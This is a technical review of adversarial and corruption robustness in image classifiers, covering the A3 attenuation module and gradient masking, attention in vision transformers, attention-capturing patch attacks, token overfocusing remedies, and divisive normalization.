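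Even with the module off, the network was more robust under AutoAttack than the networks with FSR or EMFF in the same re-run. Training with A3 and then removing it would therefore leave an ordinary network, with slightly better clean accuracy and half a point less robust accuracy than if the module were kept. It is less clear why the training helps. The attenuated version may act as a regulariser, or the losses may push the earlier layers towards features that are harder to disturb.

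The last two rows show how much the masked channels contribute. Alone, they classify 32% of clean images correctly, so they carry some information. Yet removing them leaves clean accuracy at 85.04% and lowers AutoAttack accuracy by only 0.17 points compared with switching the module off, which keeps every channel in place. Gonçalves and colleagues point out that removal does worse than attenuation, and they take this to support FSR's argument against discarding features. However, if the masked channels were the main route for an attack, removing them should have made the network clearly more robust than switching the module off.

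So the large effect of attenuation under PGD must have another source. A likely source is that attenuation shrinks the useful channels too. If the masked channels also hold a small share of the total magnitude, f falls below one half and the useful channels shrink more than the masked ones. This would make the network less confident without changing many of its predictions.

### Why PGD and AutoAttack disagree

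Turning A3 on raises accuracy by 8.1 points under PGD-100, but by only 0.7 under C&W and 0.6 under AutoAttack, the other two gradient attacks in the table. The PGD attacks use the cross-entropy loss, which depends on the probabilities the network assigns to the classes, while C&W uses the margin between the true class and the highest-scoring other class. On the plain network, C&W with 30 steps was slightly weaker than PGD-100, but on the network with A3 it was stronger by 4.7 points. A3 therefore seems to hinder especially those attacks that use the cross-entropy loss.

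Such attacks stall when a network is extremely confident. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, showed that dividing the class scores by a constant restores the attack. AutoAttack's scale-independent loss divides the margin by the difference between the highest and the third-highest score:

DLR = −(v_true − v_rival) / (v_first − v_third)

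A common factor cancels out of this fraction.

Scores that are too small can be just as misleading. *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks* (Schwinn, Raab and colleagues, 2021) examined nineteen CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist attacks. Four had unusual scores or gradients, and each of these was more than seven percentage points more accurate under cross-entropy PGD than under stronger attacks. In the worst case, a network whose scores were all close to zero kept 52.3% accuracy under a cross-entropy attack but 7.5% under one that rescaled the scores and added noise to them. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes how to create this effect on purpose by dividing the scores by a large number at test time. This makes the network underconfident, which disrupts an attacker's search without changing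 the network's answers.

By this measure, A3 looks suspicious. A ResNet-18 with A3 and standard training is 9.7 points more accurate under PGD-100 than under AutoAttack, compared with 3.2 points for the plain network.

A small calculation suggests how attenuation could cause this, although this is an inference, not a result from any of these papers. If a network gives ten classes nearly equal scores, each has a probability of about 10%, and the cross-entropy loss is about ln 10 = 2.30. The answer is still right if the true class scores slightly higher than the others. If instead "dog" scores just above the true class, "cat", and the other classes have almost no probability, the loss is only about ln 2 = 0.69, but the answer is wrong. An attack that maximises cross-entropy may therefore reach a higher loss by shrinking all the features than by changing the answer. The margin loss is less prone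 to this problem because it is positive only when the answer is wrong.

The activations fit this account. In the network trained with A3, attacked images produced a group of weak activations that clean images did not, and attenuation moved this group close to zero. Gonçalves and colleagues interpret the group as the trace of the perturbation, which the module then suppresses. The group could equally consist of features that the attack weakened because weakening them raised the loss. Counting how many failed PGD attacks end with nearly equal class scores would help decide between the two interpretations.

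There is also some evidence against this. A3's average gain on Tiny ImageNet is 2.0 points under PGD-20 and 1.8 under AutoAttack, compared with 6.3 and 2.4 on CIFAR-10, so whatever inflates the PGD results does not appear on every dataset. The A3 network's confidence is also much less extreme than that of the underconfident networks in Schwinn and colleagues' study. Its average confidence on clean CIFAR-10 images works out at about 66%, close to the 67% average they give for networks with ordinary confidence.

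### The checks for gradient masking

The A3 paper reports three checks based on the guidelines by Athalye and colleagues. The module passes all of them:

- Accuracy falls as the number of PGD steps rises from 1 to 200.
- Accuracy falls as the budget grows from 2/255 to 64/255.
- The gradient-free Square Attack is weaker than the three gradient attacks in AutoAttack.

These checks can rule out severe masking. They are worse at detecting an attack that optimizes the wrong objective, because such an attack still improves a little with more steps and a larger budget.

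An earlier defence, geometry-aware instance-reweighted adversarial training (GAIRAT), illustrates the difficulty. It gives more weight to training images near the boundary between classes, and its reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 53.76% under PGD-20. Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, multiplied the class scores by ten while computing the perturbations, and accuracy fell to 43.89%. The same change weakened the attack on ordinary adversarial training, where measured accuracy rose from 46.73% to 52.61%. Running PGD for 200 steps had not revealed the problem with GAIRAT.

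*One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (2022) later repeated the test with four different multipliers. GAIRAT and a similar method, MAIL, again tended to lose accuracy as the multiplier grew. AutoAttack lowered the accuracy of the paper's own method more than the scaled attacks did. The paper also suggests that so many defences do better under PGD because their designers worked when PGD was the usual test.

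The AutoAttack figures are the most reliable ones for A3 too, although Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences and did not expect it to replace attacks designed for a specific defence.

Gonçalves and colleagues report no attack designed specifically for A3. One candidate, which would take little compute, is to switch the module off, compute the perturbations on the remaining network, and apply them with the module on. Removing CrossMax in this way exposed the weakness of the "ensemble everything everywhere" defence. Another option is to treat the mask and f as constants when computing the gradient, so that the gradient does not direct the attack toward useless changes in them. If either attack lowered the complete module's AutoAttack result by another 0.6 points, the benefit from rescaling would disappear, but the benefit from training might well survive.

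### Confidence and calibration

A3 makes the network less confident, which is useful if it was overconfident. Under PGD-100, the plain ResNet-18 assigned an average probability of 63.8% to its wrong answers. A3 lowered this to 43.8%, while amplification mode raised it to 87.2%.

The probability of the correct answers fell by the same amount, from 80.7% to 60.9%. The difference in probability between right and wrong answers therefore stayed at about 17 points, so confidence was hardly a better guide to which answers to trust. On clean images, the difference grew only slightly, from 34.1 to 36.4 points. Reducing all the class scores uniformly could have had a similar effect.

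The researchers also measured calibration, the agreement between a network's confidence and its accuracy. The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts predictions into bins by confidence, here fifteen of equal width, and averages the mismatch:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) · |accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

where n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and n is the total. On clean images, A3 lowered the error only from 0.072 to 0.069. Under PGD-100 it fell from 0.200 to 0.140, and under C&W from 0.154 to 0.088. Part of the improvement under PGD comes from the higher accuracy of the A3 network in that test, which may itself be overstated.

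The figures under attack are also slightly inconsistent. The ECE cannot be smaller than the difference between overall accuracy and average confidence. For the plain network under PGD-100, the difference calculated from the same paper's accuracy and confidence figures is about 0.24, above the reported ECE of 0.200. Correcting the mismatch might make A3's improvement larger, but the exact values deserve little weight until someone explains the discrepancy.

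### Sensitivity to placement

The results depend heavily on where the module is placed. By default, A3 follows the network's last block. The table shows results for other placements on CIFAR-10 with standard adversarial training.

| Network and position | Clean | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, no module | 85.04% | 49.12% | 44.28% |
| after block 1 | 85.27% | 52.12% | 47.02% |
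| after block 2 | 84.61% | 51.19% | 46.06% |
| after block 3 | 79.11% | 51.07% | 44.75% |
| after block 4 (default) | 84.37% | 58.66% | 47.28% |
| after blocks 3 and 4 | 71.13% | 44.28% | 36.87% |
| WideResNet-34-10, no module | 87.57% | 51.58% | 48.18% |
| after block 1 | 77.46% | 47.83% | 42.55% |
| after block 2 | 87.34% | 55.70% | 51.69% |
| after block 3 (default) | 86.64% | 58.33% | 51.62% |

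Gonçalves and colleagues suggest that placing the module early interferes with simple features such as edges, and that early blocks have too few channels for a meaningful mask. This could explain the poor result after the WideResNet's first block, but not the good result after the ResNet-18's first block. Two modules together did far worse than either alone, and the WideResNet lost ten points of clean accuracy with the module in one position. Anyone who adds A3 to a different architecture would have to test several positions.

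In both networks, an earlier position gives almost the same accuracy under AutoAttack as the default position at the end of the network, and higher clean accuracy. Only accuracy under PGD is much higher at the end. Shrinking the features that close to the output shrinks the class scores almost directly, so if low confidence makes the cross-entropy loss misleading, the gap between the two attacks should be largest there.

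## Self-attention in vision transformers under distribution shift and attack

A3 and the other modules described so far are optional additions to a network, but input-dependent weights are part of the basic design of a vision transformer. Its self-attention layers calculate, for each image, how much each part contributes to every other part.

Transformers often do better than convolutional networks under distribution shift. The training recipe can change the results more than the architecture does, although researchers have often credited attention. Under small adversarial perturbations, the two are about equally robust after comparable training. Attention also creates a weakness, because an attacker who controls one small patch of the image can sometimes draw most of the attention to it.

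### How attention weights the parts of an image

A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into square patches, typically 16 × 16 pixels, and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token. At that patch size, a 224 × 224 image gives 196 tokens. Many models add a class token, which accumulates information about the image's class across layers.

Each attention layer multiplies every token by three learned matrices to obtain a query q, a key k and a value v. The score of token j for token i is the dot product of i's query and j's key, divided by the square root of their length d:

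s_ij = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √d

A softmax turns these scores into positive weights that add up to one. The new token i is the weighted sum of all the values:

P_ij = e^(s_ij) / Σₘ e^(s_im)

zᵢ = Σⱼ P_ij · vⱼ

Each weight multiplies one token's value. Since the weights add up to one, attention amplifies a token only relative to the others, whose combined weight falls. A layer runs several such calculations, called heads, in parallel.

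If three tokens have attention scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If their values are 1, 1 and −1, where a positive number is evidence for "cat", the output is 0.82. If the third score rises from 0 to 5 while the other scores and the values stay the same, the weights become 0.05, 0.02 and 0.94, and the output drops to −0.87.

Separate sigmoid gates, like those in a squeeze-and-excitation block, would have limited the damage. With the same scores and values, the output would fall from 1.11 to 0.62 and stay positive, because increasing the third gate's value does not decrease the other two.

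### Why attention has no global limit on its sensitivity

A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its input. Linear layers and ReLU have finite Lipschitz constants, but Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that dot-product self-attention does not.

Their proof is easiest to follow when each token is a single number xᵢ and the scores are a · xᵢ · xⱼ, with a as the product of the learned weights. At xᵢ = 0, all the scores are zero and each of the N tokens gets the weight 1/N. The sensitivity of output i to its own token is then

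dzᵢ/dxᵢ = 1/N + a · Var(x)

where Var(x) is the variance of the tokens. The term 1/N is the sensitivity with the weights held fixed. The other term comes from the change in the weights, and it grows without limit as the tokens spread out.

With tokens 0, 10 and −10 and a = 1, the sensitivity is 0.33 + 66.7 = 67. Raising the first token from 0 to 0.1 moves its output from 0 to about 5.8, because the weights shift sharply towards the token at 10. With tokens 0, 100 and −100, the sensitivity is about 6,667.

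This result has limited relevance to image classifiers, because their pixel values are bounded and their normalisation layers keep the tokens bounded too. On any bounded set of inputs, attention has a finite Lipschitz constant. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, showed that this constant grows no faster than the square root of the number of tokens. Enlarging the image from 224 to 384 pixels per side raises the number of 16-pixel patches from 196 to 576, so the bound rises by a factor of about 1.7. This bound describes the worst case, and a trained network may be far less sensitive around real images.

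Kim and colleagues also proposed a remedy, L2 attention, whose scores depend on the distance between query and key:

s_ij = −‖qᵢ − kⱼ‖² / √d

L2 attention has a finite Lipschitz constant for inputs of any size if its queries and keys use the same learned matrix. In the example, the tokens at 10 and −10 are too far from the first token to get noticeable weight, so the first token's output would move only from 0 to 0.1. The researchers tried L2 attention in a language model, so its value for image classifiers remains to be tested.

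### Comparisons on shifted images with matched training

Early claims that vision transformers are robust were based largely on tests with distribution-shifted images. *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners* (2021) argues that attention is crucial to their robustness, partly on the evidence that convolutional networks with some form of attention almost always did better than a plain ResNet-50.

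In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) argued that such comparisons were unfair. Some compared a ResNet-50 with 25 million parameters to a transformer with 86 million, and the networks often differed in training data, training length and augmentation (random changes to the training images). They therefore compared a ResNet-50 to DeiT-S, a transformer with 22 million parameters, both trained for 100 epochs on ImageNet alone.

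They also trained the ResNet with the transformer's recipe, searched for a better recipe, and used distillation, in which one network learns to reproduce another's outputs. The table gives the error for ImageNet-C, so lower is better.

| Network | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-A accuracy | ImageNet-C error | Stylized-ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, usual recipe | 76.9% | 3.2% | 57.9% | 8.3% |
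| ResNet-50, DeiT recipe | 76.3% | 4.5% | 55.6% | 8.2% |
| ResNet-50, best recipe found | 75.7% | 6.3% | 52.3% | 10.8% |
| ResNet-50, taught by DeiT-S | 76.7% | 5.2% | 54.2% | 9.8% |
| DeiT-S | 76.8% | 12.2% | 48.0% | 13.0% |
| DeiT-S, taught by ResNet-50 | 76.2% | 10.9% | 49.3% | 11.9% |

DeiT-S was more robust in every comparison, and even when it learned from a ResNet, it remained much more robust than its teacher. Bai and colleagues concluded that the architecture was the key and that the training recipe made only a subtle difference. But the recipe had a larger effect in their own results. The best recipe closed more than half of the gap on ImageNet-C and Stylized-ImageNet, and about a third of it on ImageNet-A.

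With longer training (300 epochs), DeiT-S and a ResNet-101 twice its size had nearly the same clean accuracy (79.9% and 80.2%). The transformer's lead on ImageNet-A shrank to 1.6 points, but it still led by about three points on each of the other two sets.

### Separating attention from the rest of the transformer

Matching size, data and training recipe rules those out as explanations, but a transformer differs from a ResNet in more than attention. In *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2022) built three of the other differences into convolutional networks. They split the image into patches at the start, used larger filters, and removed some of the activation and normalisation layers. These networks have no attention-like operation, but they were at least as robust as transformers on shifted images. Two of the researchers had also worked on the 2021 comparison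 that credited attention.

In *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022) similarly found no clear winner between transformers and ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that borrows from transformer design. They also found that both kinds of network relied too much on texture and background.

Another useful control is to change only the transformer's attention function. *Your Attention Matters* (Tamayo-Rousseau, Zhao et al., 2025) did this with five functions, tuning the settings for each on clean data and testing the networks on images with artificial fog. Accuracy in fog was 67.0% with softmax attention and 61.5% with sigmoid attention on CIFAR-10, 33.5% and 24% on CIFAR-100, and 63% and 49% on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

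Sigmoid attention also had lower clean accuracy, but it lost a larger share of that accuracy in fog on all three datasets. The competition between tokens that caused the problem in the three-token example therefore did no visible harm here. However, fog covers the whole image, so no single token should stand out because of it.

### Adding attention over channels

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding The Robustness in Vision Transformers*, made the strongest case that attention itself improves robustness. They trained a ResNet-50 with the DeiT recipe. Adding squeeze-and-excitation blocks raised its accuracy on ImageNet-C from 43.9% to 50.1%. With a different way of shrinking the feature maps as well, it reached 52.1% on ImageNet-C and 80.2% on clean images. A transformer of similar size had similar clean accuracy, 79.9%, but reached 58.0% on ImageNet-C.

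They attribute the advantage to grouping. In the middle layers of a transformer, tokens from the same object become more alike while random noise in the input fades. They also show that, under certain assumptions, attention has the same form as one step of an algorithm that compresses noisy data into clusters. This match makes the explanation plausible, but it does not prove that a trained network works this way.

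From this idea they developed the fully attentional network (FAN), which adds attention over channels. In the simplest version, channels take the place of tokens, so a softmax decides how much each channel contributes to each other channel. This is expensive, and the softmax leaves most channels with tiny weights. Their efficient version computes one sigmoid gate per channel:

g_c = σ((W · softmax(Z))_c · softmax(Z̄) / √n)

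Here Z holds every channel's values at the n tokens, Z̄ is the average over the channels, and both softmaxes run over the tokens. A channel's gate depends on how well the locations where it is active match those where the channels are active on average. A squeeze-and-excitation gate depends only on each channel's average over the tokens, which contains no information about location.

| Small transformer | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-C accuracy | Share that survives |
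|---|---|---|---|
| no channel attention | 79.9% | 58.1% | 72.7% |
| softmax over channels | 81.3% | 61.7% | 75.9% |
| squeeze-and-excitation | 81.2% | 62.0% | 76.4% |
| efficient channel attention | 82.5% | 64.6% | 78.3% |

The FAN has 28 million parameters and the plain transformer 22 million, so size may explain part of the gain. The efficient gates' lead over squeeze-and-excitation is better evidence, because those two versions need almost the same memory. It suggests that spatial information makes a channel gate work better on corrupted images.

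The comparison with other architectures is closer than the paper's conclusion implies. On ImageNet-C, ConvNeXt-T was more accurate than DeiT-S (59.1% against 58.1%), while DeiT-S kept a larger share of its clean accuracy, but only by 0.7 points. Swin-T, a transformer that restricts attention to small windows of the image, did worse than both, with 55.4%, so attention alone does not guarantee robustness. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a window with no important content forces the softmax to pick out unimportant tokens.

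Channel gates may also be a disadvantage when whole input channels change. *Channel Vision Transformers* (2023) studies microscope images with eight colour channels, some of which may be missing at test time. With standard training, a FAN reached 65.1% accuracy and a plain ViT 52.1%, but the paper suggests that a FAN is more sensitive to missing channels because it relies on correlations between channels.

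### Where the comparison on shifted images stands now

In *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) tested more than 40 classifiers on generated images with 14 kinds of shift, such as snow, fog and cartoon style, each at five strengths. They report relative corruption error, which is a network's loss of accuracy divided by that of AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012. The networks in the table are similar in size.

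| Network | Training | Relative corruption error |
|---|---|---|
| VMamba | supervised | 0.574 |
| ViT-B/16 | DeiT-3 recipe | 0.610 |
| ViT-B/16 | DINO, self-supervised first | 0.636 |
| ViT-B/16 | MoCo v3, self-supervised first | 0.669 |
| ConvNeXt-B | supervised | 0.686 |
| ViT-B/16 | supervised, larger dataset first | 0.722 |
| ViT-B/16 | MAE, self-supervised first | 0.732 |
| ResNet-152 | supervised | 0.790 |
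| ViT-B/16 | supervised, older recipe | 0.926 |

Six of the nine rows in the table are essentially the same transformer. Differences in training changed its error by 0.32, more than the difference between any two of the other architectures. The best network in the table, VMamba, passes information along a sequence of patches instead of using self-attention, although, like the transformer, it computes some of its weights from the input.

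The ranking also depends on the strength of the shift. The older ViT at first did better than the other networks, but did worse as the images looked more like paintings. Dünkel and colleagues acknowledge that generated images can also contain unintended changes, so small differences in the table mean little.

*In Transformer We Trust?* (February 2026), a review, is more favourable to transformers. It reports that they consistently outperform convolutional networks under natural shifts, and attributes this to their greater reliance on shape. It also reports that they are more vulnerable than ResNets to subtle changes in an image's phase, the part of its frequency spectrum that determines where edges and shapes lie.

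Changing the attention mechanism can still help. *Closing the Loop with Fixed-Point Self-Attention* (2026) replaces standard attention in a ViT-B/16 with a version that repeats its calculation to approach a stable result. Clean accuracy on ImageNet rose from 84.6% to 86.3%. The network also had lower error on ImageNet-C than deeper, wider and adaptive-depth transformers that used the same computation, so extra computation alone does not explain the gain.

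The evidence indicates that well-trained transformers are modestly more robust than well-trained convolutional networks under many distribution shifts, but it does not show that attention is necessary for that robustness.

### Small perturbations

Bai and colleagues also compared DeiT-S and ResNet-50 under attack. Without adversarial training, DeiT-S kept 22.1% accuracy under AutoAttack and ResNet-50 kept 17.8%, but only with a tiny perturbation budget of 0.001, about a quarter of one 8-bit colour step. With a budget of 4/255, the accuracy of both models fell to zero.

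Adversarial training at first failed on DeiT-S, which reached only about 4% accuracy under a five-step PGD attack. Heavy augmentation and adversarial perturbations together made the training images too hard to learn. Increasing the augmentation gradually over the first ten epochs raised accuracy to about 44%.

The adversarially trained DeiT-S had 35.50% accuracy under AutoAttack, while ResNet-50 had 26.41%. The two networks differed in their activation functions as well as in their use of attention. Replacing the ResNet's ReLU with GELU, the smooth function that DeiT uses, raised its accuracy to 35.51%. Peng and colleagues later found a similar benefit from SiLU, another smooth function.

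Matching the activation functions changed the conclusion, because it removed a nine-point difference that could easily have been credited to attention. Both GELU networks scored 4.8 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD-100, so there is no sign that the transformer's gradients hindered PGD more than the ResNet's did.

Larger networks give a similar picture. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, list four adversarially trained classifiers with their accuracy under AutoAttack on 1,000 ImageNet images, at a budget of 4/255:

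| Network | Type | Parameters | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | convolutional | 45 million | 71.0% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | transformer | 87 million | 74.7% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | convolutional | 198 million | 78.8% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | transformer | 197 million | 79.7% | 62.3% |

The fairest comparison is between ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L, which have similar sizes and training recipes. Swin-L, the transformer, leads by 2.2 points, or 22 images, which is too few to support a firm conclusion. The ResNet-101 is much smaller than the ViT and had a shorter, simpler training schedule, so the 7.5-point difference between them is weak evidence about the effect of attention.

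In the same study, people judged which network was right on images generated to make two of these networks disagree. Each of the two transformers and two convolutional networks matched people's answers on only about half of the images made to set it against another network, as chance would predict. Neither design has therefore made robust classifiers categorize images as people do.

Researchers still know little about what attention contributes during adversarial training. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) observes that earlier comparisons mostly measure final performance and do not analyse how attention affects learning.

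### Patches that capture attention

A patch attack can change pixels arbitrarily, but only within a small area of the image. In a vision transformer, that area can coincide with a single token, and self-attention can then pass information from that token to every other token in the next layer.

Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022) found in *Give Me Your Attention* that ordinary gradient attacks make poor use of the attention weights. By the product rule, the gradient of an attention layer has one part that runs through the values and another through the attention weights. In the transformers they examined, the part through the attention weights was typically about twenty times smaller, so it contributed little to the attack.

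The cause is the softmax. Suppose the third token in the earlier example starts with a score of −5. Its weight is 0.0007, and the slope of the weight is about the same, so a small increase in the score seems useless. Yet raising the score to 5 would give the token 94% of the weight. The gradient at −5 barely reflects this, much as gradients did not reflect the jumps in k-winners-take-all.

The researchers therefore added a term to the attack's objective that rewards high pre-softmax attention scores for the patch, because the gradient does not vanish before the softmax. They placed a patch of 16 × 16 pixels in the top left corner of 1,000 ImageNet images and optimised its contents for 250 steps. None of the networks was adversarially trained. The last column gives results with an added term that draws the class token's attention to the patch.

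| Network | Clean accuracy | Ordinary patch attack | With attention term |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 80.6% | 49.0% | – |
| ViT-B | 85.0% | 3.1% | 0.1% |
| ViT-B, 384-pixel images | 86.4% | 13.2% | 1.9% |
| DeiT-B | 82.0% | 16.8% | 13.1% |
| DeiT-B, 384-pixel images | 82.0% | 41.7% | 40.6% |

The patch covers 0.5% of a 224-pixel image and 0.17% of a 384-pixel one. In DETR, a transformer-based object detector, a patch smaller than 0.64% of the image reduced the detection score from 54.4 to 2.1, even though the evaluation ignored objects mostly under the patch.

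These results reverse an earlier finding. Bai and colleagues measured 47.7% accuracy for DeiT-S and 19.7% for a plain ResNet-50 under an attack that searches through textures without using gradients. That gap came from training too, since a ResNet-50 trained with two of DeiT's augmentation methods reached 52.4%. A gradient-free attack also cannot target the attention scores directly. In the later experiments, ViT-B had 49.8% accuracy under a random-search attack, compared with 0.1% under the best gradient attack. High accuracy under gradient-free attacks is therefore weak evidence that attention is safe.

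The conclusion that transformers are worse needs qualifying. Placing the patch in a corner may unusually favour a ResNet, and Lovisotto and colleagues note that a patch in the centre could do more harm to a convolutional network. ViT-B and DeiT-B also differ by almost 39 points on the larger images despite having the same basic architecture, which suggests that training matters a great deal.

The theory does not explain why DeiT-B was more robust than ViT-B. It predicts that attention is easier to capture when the learned query and key matrices magnify their inputs strongly, but in the first six layers, DeiT-B's matrices magnify their inputs about three to eight times as strongly as ViT-B's. Strong magnification may make the attack possible, but something else determines how much the final prediction degrades.

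### Spreading attention over more tokens

If a few tokens receive most of the attention, disturbing them disturbs the whole network. Guo, Stutz and Schiele (2023), in *Robustifying Token Attention for Vision Transformers*, call this concentration of attention token overfocusing. They found it in several transformers, including FAN. When they added noise to an image, attention often shifted to a completely different set of tokens.

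They proposed two remedies. The first, token-aware average pooling (TAP), averages each token with its neighbours before each attention layer, so useful information spreads to more tokens. A small predictor sets how far apart these neighbours lie, or leaves the token unchanged.

The attention diversification loss (ADL) acts only during training. It first removes weights below 2/N, twice the share each of the N tokens would get if attention were uniform. Then it penalises the similarity between each token's remaining weights Âᵢ and the average Ā over all tokens:

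L_ADL = (1/N) · Σᵢ (Âᵢ · Ā) / (‖Âᵢ‖ · ‖Ā‖)

For three tokens, this loss is 1 when all of them give nearly all their attention to the third, and 0.58 when each attends only to itself.

The table shows the effect on a FAN for ImageNet. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the errors on ImageNet-C, each divided by AlexNet's, so the figures are not directly comparable with the plain errors above.

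| Version | Parameters | Clean accuracy | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAN | 50.4 million | 83.9% | 46.1 |
| with fixed 3 × 3 averaging | 50.4 million | 83.6% | 45.6 |
| with an extra 3 × 3 convolution | 79.4 million | 84.0% | 45.9 |
| with TAP | 50.7 million | 84.3% | 44.9 |
| with ADL | 50.4 million | 84.0% | 44.4 |
| with TAP and ADL | 50.7 million | 84.3% | 43.7 |

TAP adds about 1% more computation, and ADL adds none at test time. The extra convolution added far more parameters and helped far less, so size does not explain the result. TAP and ADL together also lowered the error of DeiT-B by 1.9 points and Swin-B by 2.5. On FAN, the gain was largest for pixelated images (6.5 points) and Gaussian noise (6.3 points), but only 0.3 points for out-of-focus blur.

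ADL helped FAN more than the other remedy did, and it changes only how the network is trained. With ADL alone, each token attended mostly to itself. Such a layer passes its input on almost unchanged, like a skip connection, so part of the added stability probably comes from making attention depend less on the image. With both remedies, Guo and colleagues found this pattern in two of the last layer's eight heads, while the other six still used information from the whole image.

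Doubly stochastic attention, one of the five functions Tamayo-Rousseau and colleagues compared, is a stricter way to prevent overfocusing. It rescales the weights repeatedly until the attention each token receives adds up to one, as the attention each token gives already does. In the three-token example, if all three tokens give the third a weight of 0.94, it receives about 2.8 in total, which the constraint would cut to 1.

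When the networks were trained on clean images and tested on foggy ones, the benefit was inconsistent. Accuracy was 0.2 points higher than with softmax on CIFAR-10 and 0.5 higher on Imagenette, but 4.5 lower on CIFAR-100. The constraint might help more against adversarial patches, which these tests did not include. However, it limits the total attention a patch can receive, not the share from any one token, so an attacker could stay within the limit by drawing attention from the class token alone.

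### When concentrated attention is useful

Overfocusing may also be protective. Many transformers develop massive activations, a handful of activations that are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Earlier work linked them to attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a large share of the attention but carry little meaning.

In *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) found that massive activations tend to appear during training at the same time as robustness to small perturbations. They argue that a very large activation pushes the network's internal state away from the boundaries at which its units switch on or off, so a small change to the image flips fewer units. Rao and colleagues also observed distant gate boundaries after adversarial training.

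In a test for a causal link, setting the four largest activations in a small ViT to zero reduced clean accuracy from 71.9% to 59.4%. It also reduced the share of predictions that an attack left unchanged from 39.8% to 21.9%. Setting four random activations to zero had almost no effect.

The test shows that the network depends on these activations, but removing them also amplifies all the others, because normalisation layers keep the overall size of their inputs roughly constant. As with gates, replacing each massive activation with its average over many images would disrupt the network less than removing it. In language models, this replacement hardly changes ordinary performance, because the activations are nearly the same for every input. If image classifiers also kept their resistance to attack after the replacement, the protection would come from a constant that the network has learned,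 not from a response to the image.

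## Rescaling features on corrupted images: divisive normalization and test-time adaptation

The softmax in self-attention divides each token's weight by a total over all tokens. Divisive normalization similarly divides each feature by a constant plus the activity of its neighbours. It comes from models of the visual cortex, and researchers have tried it in classifiers as a protection against noise, blur and weather. Test-time adaptation serves the same purpose, but computes its scales from a whole batch or stream of test images. It has greatly reduced errors on corrupted images, but lets one person's images affect the predictions for another's.

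### Dividing a feature by its neighbours

Suppose the features are never negative, as after a ReLU. Divisive normalization replaces feature xᵢ with

xᵢ′ = xᵢ / (c + Σⱼ wⱼ · xⱼ)

The sum runs over a pool of neighbours, which usually includes the feature itself. The constant c and the weights wⱼ can be fixed or learned. Divisive normalization multiplies the feature by a gate, 1/(c + Σⱼ wⱼ · xⱼ), which shrinks as the pool becomes more active.

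With features of 4 and 2, a constant of 1 and weights of 1, the divisor is 7 and the outputs are 0.571 and 0.286. Doubling both inputs raises the divisor to 13 and the outputs only to 0.615 and 0.308. The table shows the effect of multiplying both inputs by a common factor.

| Common factor | Inputs | Outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.2 and 0.1 | 0.154 and 0.077 |
| 0.5 | 2 and 1 | 0.500 and 0.250 |
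| 1 | 4 and 2 | 0.571 and 0.286 |
| 2 | 8 and 4 | 0.615 and 0.308 |
| 20 | 80 and 40 | 0.661 and 0.331 |

Halving an image's contrast roughly halves the responses in a network's first layer, because the filters there respond to differences between neighbouring pixels. Divisive normalization removes most of this change and keeps the ratio between the two features at 2 to 1.

The protection depends on how large the constant c is relative to S, the weighted sum over the pool. A 1% rise in all the inputs raises each output by about c/(c + S) percent. This is 1/7 of a percent, or 0.14%, in the example. It is 0.77% for the faintest inputs in the table, because the constant makes up most of the divisor there, so the divisor grows much less than the inputs do.

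The gate also makes each output less sensitive to changes in its own input feature. With the divisor held at 7, the first output would rise by 0.143 per unit of input. But the divisor grows along with the feature, which reduces the rise by 0.082, to 0.061. This reduction comes from the second term of the product rule, the same term that made the steep sigmoid gate so fragile.

Independent noise is harder to deal with. As in squeeze-and-excitation, random errors mostly cancel in a large pool, so the divisor hardly changes and the division shrinks signal and noise by the same factor. After a ReLU, the errors add up instead. Suppose the pool also contains 60 features that are silent on the clean image, and noise raises them to 0.1 on average. The divisor grows from 7 to 13, and the two real features fall to 0.308 and 0.154. The layer's total output stays below one, so later layers don't receive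 unusually large values, but the division doesn't make the signal any clearer.

Another drawback of a small pool is that noise in one feature spreads to the others. If noise raises the second feature from 2 to 4, the first feature's output falls from 0.571 to 0.444 even though its input hasn't changed.

### From the visual cortex to image classifiers

*Learning Divisive Normalization in Primary Visual Cortex* describes a model that learned from data which neurons normalize which others. The model predicted the responses of neurons in macaque primary visual cortex (V1) better than models without divisive normalization, and almost as well as the best deep networks.

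*Implementing Divisive Normalization in CNNs Improves Robustness to Common Image Corruptions* (Cirincione, Verrier and colleagues, 2022) added a divisive normalization layer to a convolutional network whose first stage imitates V1. The resulting network, VOneNetDN, kept 99% of the standard network's clean accuracy, and its accuracy on common corruptions was 18% higher in relative terms. For instance, if the standard network classified 30% of the corrupted images correctly, VOneNetDN would classify about 35% correctly.

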